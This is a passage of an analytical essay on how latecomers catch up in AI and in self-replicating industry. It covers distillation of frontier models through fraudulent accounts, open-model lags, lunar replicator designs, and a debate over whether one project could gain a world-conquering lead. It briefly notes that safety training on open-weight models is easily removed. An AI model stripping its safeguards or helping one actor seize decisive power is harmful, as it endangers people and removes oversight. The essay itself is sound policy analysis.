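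The ministry is right about the technique. The American company Thinking Machines used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*. But Thinking Machines had a legal way to do this because Moonshot had published Kimi's weights, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competitors. The ministry's argument also doesn't address the complaint about fraudulent accounts.

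### How much distillation helped

An American official quoted in The Straits Times said the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

CNAS thinks the contribution is large but doesn't put a figure on it. It argues that companies in such a competitive market would be making "a remarkable strategic error" if they put this much effort into something that wasn't worthwhile. That is a good reason to believe distillation is worth its cost, but the cost may be small compared with that of developing the same skills independently. Measuring the effect would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model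 nor the data, and that such an experiment could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

The essay *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) accepts that answers from leading models give a new model a very good start in reasoning, but argues that they are not the main driver of Chinese progress and that losing them would do little harm. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* similarly expects the loss to be a temporary setback, mostly for independent companies, because the large technology firms have more data of their own.

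It is also getting harder to tell whose model a follower has learned from. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today* that the best open-weight models are now good enough to be teachers themselves. A Chinese company could therefore distil only from other Chinese models and still benefit indirectly from American ones.

Companies with little computing power have the most reason to distil. Anthropic spent over ten times more on computing in 2025 than MiniMax and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). But distillation can't fully make up for that shortage, because the new model's abilities depend partly on the computing power available to train it, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes. The ability to use outside knowledge also matters, as it did in rocketry, and the accused companies already had a good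 deal of it.

### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in the first five months of 2026, according to Epoch AI. For each day, Epoch AI took the open model with the highest score on an index of many tests and measured the time since the best model in the world was last not significantly better. The average lag grew to six months when the open model had to score strictly higher.

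The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that the best open-weight model was 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in cyber security. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, identified that model as GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu). On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as a Claude model from February. On longer simulated attacks, including one that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, it matched a Claude model from November 2025. AISI warns that these results do not measure other abilities.

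CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, also tested GLM-5.2 and found its overall abilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from December 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* contains two later measurements.

| Measured by | What the test covered | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | An index of many tests | 4 months, or 6 with the stricter method |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber security | 4 to 7 months |
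| CAISI, 2026 | Overall abilities of GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber security | 6 to 7 months |

The true lag is probably somewhat longer than the four months on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that the gap is almost twice what public tests show. Even a lag of eight months would be much shorter than the one in chipmaking, where SMIC was about five years behind TSMC.

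A short lag does not show that copying caused it. These studies compare open models with closed ones, without separating the models that copied from the rest. A company could also stay only a few months behind by reading published research, hiring well and having good ideas of its own. The trends don't clearly follow the reported copying either. Anthropic said in February that the campaigns were growing, yet the average lag Epoch AI found for 2026 was slightly longer than the three months it found for January 2023 to October 2025. The lag AISI found in cyber security did shrink, after being 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Checking whether particular companies fell behind after losing access to American models would be more informative, though changes in their supply of chips could easily hide the effect.

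### A copied model and a recruited engineer

A follower that copies an AI model doesn't have to move an engineer's family or deal with a strike like Gröttrup's. The main advantage is that the follower could run thousands of copies at once, each working on a different fault. The Soviets had only one Magnus and one Hoch to help with the guidance fault in 1947.

Each of those copies needs computing power, but running a model can be cheap. At the prices AISI used, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model. A follower with few chips could run some copies but might struggle to run thousands, and training a successor model would be harder still.

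A copied model stays the same unless its new owner trains it further. The Germans on Gorodomlya also fell behind, but an engineer with interesting work keeps learning, as Bringer did in France. MiniMax's quick switch to the newest Claude suggests that followers highly value having the latest model. A customer who rents access can move to each new version when it comes out, but may lose everything when the owner withdraws access. Someone who holds the weights can keep using the model, but doesn't get the new versions.

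How well the maker's restrictions carry over also depends on how the follower gets the model. A rented model keeps its owner's restrictions, and the owner can watch for misuse. A model with published weights may still be trained to refuse harmful requests, but according to AISI, new users can often undo that training easily. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep such safeguards. A follower can also add its own restrictions. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write censorship-safe answers to politically sensitive questions, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to avoid those subjects.

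An experienced engineer can still offer inside knowledge that a copied model may lack. Liang drew on his years at the leading company when he told Samsung to skip a generation of chips. A model could give similar advice only if it were trained on the leader's unpublished results, and a company has good reason to leave those out of a model it sells to the public.

### What a copy would lack in a factory

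A company that copies an AI model can start using it to write software almost at once. To run a factory, it would also need information that the model is unlikely to contain, such as how a particular machine drifts as it warms up, or which batches of material failed and why. It would need suppliers who can make the parts and test results for its own products. Dornberger's engineers were still learning such things from failed missiles after they thought the V-2 was ready for mass production. In a modern example from Forethought, the United States has to rediscover all of ASML's progress before it can make more chips.

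AI could plausibly regenerate much of this information. Many copies could read every sensor in a plant, compare possible causes of a fault and choose the experiment most likely to distinguish between them. They could also learn from products the follower buys and takes apart, since Forethought thinks it unrealistic to keep all chips, phones and robots from a rival. The follower might not need the leader's plant data at all. Forethought imagines American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to make robots with their existing factories and machines. The workers and their machines would supply the local knowledge needed to complement the AI's general skill.

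China seems to be preparing for something like this with less advanced AI. In January 2026, eight government agencies published a plan for AI in manufacturing that encourages companies to train and distil models for industrial use, according to The Straits Times. The plan does not tell companies to distil American models. A small model that has learned general skills from a larger one could still be very useful to a factory that can train it further on its own records.

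The argument against relying on copies of an AI system is that faster thinking doesn't speed up physical tests. North American's engineers, for example, had to fix their unstable engine by trial and error. Thousands of copies of the same model may also make the same mistake, which only an experiment would then reveal.

In an invented example, a latecomer needs five years to get a new kind of factory working. It spends two years on design and analysis and three on twelve three-month rounds of building and testing. If AI makes the design and analysis ten times faster, the total falls from 60 months to about 38. More copies of the AI would hardly help after that, because even instant design would leave 36 months of testing. But if better advice also halves the number of rounds, the total falls to about 20 months.

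The disagreement is mostly about how many rounds of testing AI can make unnecessary. A follower with enough money could run some tests at the same time, but not those that depend on earlier results. The Peenemünde veterans' advice probably shortened North American's testing but didn't replace it. AI systems might do better than a few visiting experts. Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on its furniture-assembly test rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, which is fast progress in reasoning about physical objects. But the test used only 60 photos of three pieces of furniture, and a camera can't show the cause of many industrial faults.

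A follower might also copy the missing information, since a factory's machine settings and test records are often computer files. Together with a copied model, these files could spare the follower many rounds of testing, but only if it had much the same machines and materials. The suppliers of those machines and materials are much harder to copy. Even with all of ASML's files, China would not have Zeiss's mirrors until a Chinese company learned to make them.

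## Catching up in self-replicating industry: what the precedent predicts

Nobody has yet built a factory that can make a complete copy of itself. The machines in a large industrial economy together make nearly all of its machines, but only with millions of people running them. Forecasts about latecomers to self-replicating industry therefore rest on paper designs and on cases like the V-2, in which the follower was trying to copy a technology that did not replicate itself.

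The designs are rough, but they show what a latecomer would have to obtain. They also suggest a doubling time, which determines how far behind a given delay would leave it.

### Two designs for the Moon

In 1980 a NASA summer study worked out how a factory on the Moon might copy itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a 100-ton "seed", very roughly what four Apollo missions could have delivered. Robots pave a site 120 metres across, raise a canopy of solar cells over it and set up machinery to dig lunar soil, extract metals and other materials, and make and assemble parts. Unpacking takes a year. The factory then produces 100 tons of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

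The study claims that output could reach about a million tons a year after ten working years. Its growth table counts these as twenty calendar years, presumably because a solar-powered factory stands idle through the lunar night. The claim assumes that all the finished factories cooperate in building the next one. If each builds only its own copy, capacity doubles every two calendar years, and output after ten working years is 51,200 tons, about a twenty-fourth as much. Even this slower growth depends on figures the team called crude. Its estimates for the mass of the machines that make the parts range from 137 kilograms to 20 tons.

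The hard part of self-replication is closure, the engineers' term for a system's ability to supply all its own needs. A machine added to make a missing part has parts of its own, and some of those may require yet another machine. The process ends only if each part requires, on average, less than one new kind of part. Freitas and Gilbreath thought full closure was possible in principle, but they also cited studies of simpler space factories, which did not copy themselves, that put attainable closure at 90 to 96 per cent. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, which weigh little but are hard to make.

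Supplying the last few per cent of the factory's materials takes much more lunar soil than supplying the rest. The team compared three possible mixes of materials. For all three, processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of product supplied more than 90 per cent of what the factory needed. Supplying all of it took 45 kilograms for the simplest mix and nearly 3,000 for one based on what American industry consumes.

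Importing the vitamin parts also gets expensive, because the imports grow as fast as the industry. If NASA's factory imported 5 per cent of its output of 51,200 tons, it would need more than 2,500 tons of parts from Earth every year. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposes making computer chips on the Moon within a few decades. The plan starts with about 8 tons of equipment too simple to copy itself: diggers, chemical plants, 3D printers and humanoid robots, all controlled from Earth. This equipment makes a cruder second generation, which is two and a half times as heavy for the same work because the metal is poor. Later generations improve, and the sixth makes everything it needs.

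The fast version of Metzger and colleagues' plan sends 41 tons from Earth in all and ends with up to 40,000 tons of equipment on the Moon. The slow version sends 12 tons over about 20 years and ends with 156 tons on the Moon. They say the benefits of the slow version arrive eight years later than those of the fast one. To make up the 256-fold difference in that time, the industry would have to double about once a year.

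This spreadsheet model leaves out the cost of developing the technology and paying the operators. Its results are also sensitive to printer speed. With the commercial printers of the time, each generation could have taken up to ten years to make the next. Metzger and colleagues hoped to solve this by printing moulds and casting most of the parts. *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity (2016)* also describes a replicating space industry as technologically feasible and estimates that it will take several decades to establish.

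In an essay, Forethought uses a different method and reaches a similar doubling time. It estimates that after the arrival of AGI, meaning AI that can do the full range of human mental work, the world's machines and factories could double in about a year, and finds it plausible that they could eventually double in weeks. Doubling times of one year and of three months are therefore both reasonable for calculating the effect of a lag, though nobody has demonstrated either.

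### What a latecomer would have to get

| What it needs | Channel that could supply it | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Designs | Documents, or hardware that engineers take apart | The reasons for the designers' choices, and what they tried that failed |
| Process know-how | People, or a copied AI model together with the leader's plant records | Tests on the latecomer's own machines and materials |
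| Parts it cannot make | Hardware, which it must buy again for every copy | Any assurance that the seller will go on selling |
| Launch, for industry in space | Hardware, a rented service, or people who can build rockets | Permission, if the leader or its allies own the rockets |
| Sites | None of the four | The latecomer has to get there in time or negotiate |

Harrison ranked hardware above people in the Soviet case, and replicators would strengthen the case for hardware. Ten captured V-2s gave the Soviet Union only ten missiles, made of alloys its factories could not produce, whereas a working replicator would have to contain the means of making its own materials. Freitas and Gilbreath review an early idea of von Neumann's, in which a machine surrounded by spare parts follows instructions on a tape to assemble a duplicate of itself, then copies the tape into the duplicate. Anyone who obtained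 such a machine would also have its drawings and production process, and after enough doublings would have an industry.

So a leader would have a strong reason not to sell or share a seed, although competition between its companies might lead one of them to sell one anyway. Freitas and Gilbreath describe the physicist Freeman Dyson's suggestion that a company might sell developing countries an "egg machine", which would grow into a full set of basic industries within a few years. The seller could keep some control by leaving the machine a few per cent short of closure, so that customers would have to come back for chips whenever they wanted another copy.

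A latecomer that couldn't get a seed would have to build one, and its main obstacle would be process know-how. Metzger and colleagues expect lunar industry to advance quickly partly because technologists on Earth already know how to do most of what it needs. A latecomer could use whatever part of this knowledge is public and get more from a copied AI model or hired engineers.

### What a lag costs

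Suppose that the leader and the follower start with seeds of the same size, and that both industries double every D months. After t months the leader's industry has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). If the follower started L months later, its industry has grown by 2^((t − L)/D). Dividing one by the other gives the leader's advantage:

advantage = 2^(L/D)

If the leader and the follower keep doubling at the same rate, the ratio of their sizes doesn't depend on the time t, although the gap in tons keeps growing.

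| Lag | Doubling every year | Doubling every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months, as between open and closed AI models in early 2026 | 1.3 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 41 months, from Germany's surrender to the R-1 tests of October 1948 | 11 to 1 | 13,000 to 1 |
| 5 years, as between SMIC and TSMC | 32 to 1 | 1 million to 1 |

The Soviet Union did well to build and fire its own copy of the V-2 within 41 months, but a follower that did equally well in self-replicating industry could still be hopelessly behind. The leader's advantage depends on how many times its industry doubles during the lag, so doubling half as fast helps the follower as much as halving the lag. If industry doubled every two years, as in NASA's simpler design, a 41-month lag would give the leader an advantage of only about 3 to 1.

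The calculation assumes that the seeds are equal, but a follower can make up for a late start by starting bigger. If both industries double every year, a follower that starts 41 months late would need a seed 11 times the size of the leader's to draw level. A country with a lot of factories might manage that. If they double every three months, the follower would need 1.3 million tons of equipment to match a leader that had started with 100 tons.

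It also assumes that both sides grow at the same rate. If the leader's industry doubles every 12 months and the follower's every 6, the follower catches up 41 months after it starts. If the follower's doubles every 9 months, catching up takes more than ten years. Followers sometimes have the better design because they can see the leader's mistakes. They can also gain when the leader stops. If a leader in replicator industry paused for as long as the United States paused its work on intercontinental missiles after 1947, it would lose roughly an 11-fold advantage at a one-year doubling time.

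Growth could also accelerate, which would hurt the follower. Forethought thinks this is likely after AGI, because output could go into building more AI and robots, which would produce more output. In a hypothetical example, the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before. A leader 18 months ahead has completed two doublings when the follower starts, so it is 4 times as big. Four and a half months later, the leader has completed two more doublings while the follower is still in its first, and the leader is 13 times as big.

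The essay adds that a country that stopped trading could outgrow everyone else only if it started with more than half of world output, because the other countries could trade among themselves and grow as a bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, but Forethought thinks it could pass half by leading in AI, and points out that Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution.

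Finally, no industry can double forever. By one argument in the NASA study, six-sided factories packed together on flat ground could double only six times before their neighbours blocked further growth. The team thought that moving materials through the interior could get around this. But about three billion of its factories would cover the Moon, and a single seed would reach that number in fewer than 32 doublings. The follower catches up if the leader reaches such a limit on its own territory and the follower has equally good territory elsewhere, but if both are drawing on the same territory, the leader may already have taken most of it.

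Even a large industrial lead may not give the leader much power over the follower. The American economy is more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet Russia's nuclear weapons severely limit what the United States can make it do. A much bigger industry might eventually produce a defence against those weapons, but we can't infer that from its size alone.

### From a lag in AI to a lag in industry

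The four-month figure in the table compares AI models. It does not forecast how long catching up in self-replicating industry would take, because a follower with an equally good model still has to build a factory.

If both sides need two years to build their first seed, the industrial lag stays at four months. If the follower needs a year longer, because it has fewer suppliers or can't buy some of the parts, the lag becomes 16 months. The leader then has 2.5 times as much industry as the follower if industry doubles every year, and 40 times as much if it doubles every three months. A follower with more factories and better suppliers could also finish first, despite having the weaker AI.

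The history of rockets suggests that the difference in building time could easily be most of the lag. Soviet engineers had a whole V-2 factory to study by the summer of 1945 and still needed about three years to make and fire their own copy. AI might greatly shorten that kind of work, but the follower would still have to wait for machines and test results.

### Would secrets leak faster too?

A follower's lag depends partly on how fast it learns what the leader has done. If AI speeds up research everywhere, it might also speed up this learning and so shrink the lag. The forecaster Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the lag would mostly not shrink.

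He supposes that AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was during the Industrial Revolution. He claims that at several moments in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress were 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would be worth as much as those 30 years; if it were 100 times as fast, a lead of just under four months would be. By that measure, even the short lag of the open models in 2026 might be enough for such a conquest, but only at the very top of his range.

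Kokotajlo then asks whether anyone could keep such a lead. In his simple model, every project can use all published discoveries plus its own secret ones. The project that makes and hides the most discoveries is therefore always ahead, even if its rivals together discover more, because it can use what they publish while keeping its own discoveries secret. The lead shrinks only through leaks, spying and sales. He expects leaks and spying to stay near their present rate because "humans are still humans", working in the same sort of companies and governments. He thinks investors or a government could support a project for about five years without sales. He gives a single project at least a 30 per cent chance of getting far enough ahead to take over the world, though he says he isn't very confident in the argument.

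Critics of the model replied that a project that sells its technology can spend the income on more research, so one that keeps its technology to itself may fall behind. This would matter most in a fast-growing economy, where investors rich enough to fund the project one year might be relatively poor the next. A government that taxed the whole economy to pay for the project would avoid the problem. A company could also sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as long as it could prevent distillation.

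Kokotajlo's historical examples support his argument less than they seem to. He points out that the Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build an atomic bomb. The spies had delivered a good description of the bomb, but the Soviet Union then had to find uranium and build reactors. Much of the delay was therefore building time, which better secrecy would not have changed.

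He also notes that England failed to keep its early industrial machinery at home because people smuggled out blueprints and expertise. He thinks leaks are much easier to prevent in an AI project than in an economy. He may be right about AI, but a self-replicating industry would itself be an economy, with suppliers, customers and products that someone could take apart.

In the Forethought essay, Tom Davidson considers this sort of copying the best objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the world, mainly because of trade. Advanced AI would be most valuable when combined with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside whichever country leads. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to foreign manufacturers, so he expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States. The first robots that make more robots would then be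 spread across the world, and so would each later generation. To stop this, the American government would have to block sales its own companies wanted to make, and those companies might lose the customers to Chinese competitors.

Kokotajlo answered Davidson in 2025 by repeating that people reverse-engineering a foreign product would still work at a human pace. He added that leaks and spying would decline, because once AI systems do the research, few or no people will know the important secrets, and a spy can't take a job in a company staffed by software. Davidson replied that if AI makes designing a product 100 times faster, it should speed up copying about as much, since the copier has the same kind of help and starts with more clues. He also doubted that spies had ever mattered as much as products on sale and published results.

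Davidson and Kokotajlo disagreed because they made different assumptions about how capable the follower's own AI would be during the lag. Davidson assumed it would be nearly as good as the leader's, while Kokotajlo assumed the follower would have much worse AI or none.

Suppose that a follower's engineers need 12 months to copy a new machine without AI, while the leader's industry doubles every three months. By the time they finish, the leader's industry is 16 times as big and the machine is probably obsolete. If AI makes the work ten times faster, they finish in about five weeks, during which the leader's industry grows by about a third. This estimate is optimistic, because physical tests won't all go ten times faster.

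Davidson conceded that if AI improves very rapidly by doing its own research, a six-month lag could leave the follower with AI too weak to copy in time. But he expected this rapid improvement to end eventually. The follower's AI would then become about as good as the leader's, and if industry still had years of growth left, the follower could catch up. Kokotajlo expects the AI improvement and the industrial growth to overlap. He thinks the leader may already own more than half of the industry that matters by the time the follower has comparable AI.

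A Forethought essay imagines a company that buys $1 trillion of machines and factories and has nine months before others match its AI. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion, so the company would have to double its holdings every month to overtake it in time. Davidson originally thought this unlikely, at least immediately after AGI. He has since added a note saying that it looks more plausible if the nine months start later, after AI's rapid improvement has ended.

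Existing companies could also slow the leader down. Much of what ASML knows is in its employees' heads or on computers with no internet connection, so Davidson thinks the leader would do better to work with ASML than to replace it. ASML could then ask for a large share of the profits, or wait six months and deal with the runner-up. Kokotajlo thinks the leader could buy the company or go directly to its suppliers. Davidson doubts this would be quick, since ASML's factories contain many years of its suppliers' output.

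The German precedent supports Davidson on one point. How much a country gained from German rocketry depended heavily on its own engineers, and the leading followers in AI have capable models of their own. But Soviet and German engineers thought at the same speed, so the case can't show what happens when one side does its research a hundred times faster. If progress accelerates that much, a follower that stays four months behind on the calendar will fall further and further behind in ability. Davidson is therefore more likely to be right about the early stages, and Kokotajlo about any later stage in which AI improves mostly through its own work.

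### Claiming space before others arrive

A lead in replicator industry on Earth could fade once the leader runs out of room to grow. Forethought points out that the leader might make its lead permanent by expanding into space while it is still ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so there is far more room to grow in space. If a country produced 90 per cent of world output only because it had better technology, others would eventually learn the technology and catch up. But if it had also taken 90 per cent of the solar system's resources by then, the others would have far fewer resources left to catch up with.

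Forethought leaves open whether a country with 60 per cent of world output would end up with 60 per cent of the resources or over 90 per cent. In the simplest case, both sides claim whatever their machines can reach and keep doubling their industry until nothing is left. The leader's share then depends on the length of its lead and how fast industry doubles. If industry doubles every year, a four-month lead gives the leader 56 per cent and a 41-month lead gives it 91 per cent. If it doubles every three months, the same leads give it 72 per cent and practically everything.

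Earlier arrivals would take the best sites, which could lengthen the follower's doubling time as well. Near the Moon's poles, solar panels might power a factory for 70 per cent of the time, compared with 40 per cent closer to the equator. In Metzger and colleagues' model, that difference changes the industry's growth by more than a factor of ten. There are few such polar sites, and a follower that found them occupied would grow more slowly.

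People who study the future of space disagree about whether anyone could get a long head start there. A one-year lead would give the leader twice as much industry as its rival if industry doubles annually, and 16 times as much if it doubles every three months. Some argue that no one will get such a lead because the advantage would be so large. Anyone able to build self-replicating industry in space could presumably build it on Earth too, and every country with the technology would know the danger of waiting a year.

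Others reply that a country or company might be first in space without being first on Earth. Its rivals could be too busy competing on Earth to spend much on a project that would take years to pay off. A firm that already mined asteroids would have equipment in place, and its first solar collectors might look like part of the mining business. A head start is therefore possible, but a secret one is implausible at present. Most of the technology doesn't exist, and developing it could take a programme bigger than Apollo, which the rest of the world would notice.

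Existing space law is unlikely to settle the matter by itself. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory anywhere in space, but since 2015 American law has let companies own the materials they extract there. A leader could therefore use up much of an asteroid without claiming to own it. Other countries that want a share would do better to agree on one before anyone's industry starts doubling, while the leader still has something to gain from their cooperation.
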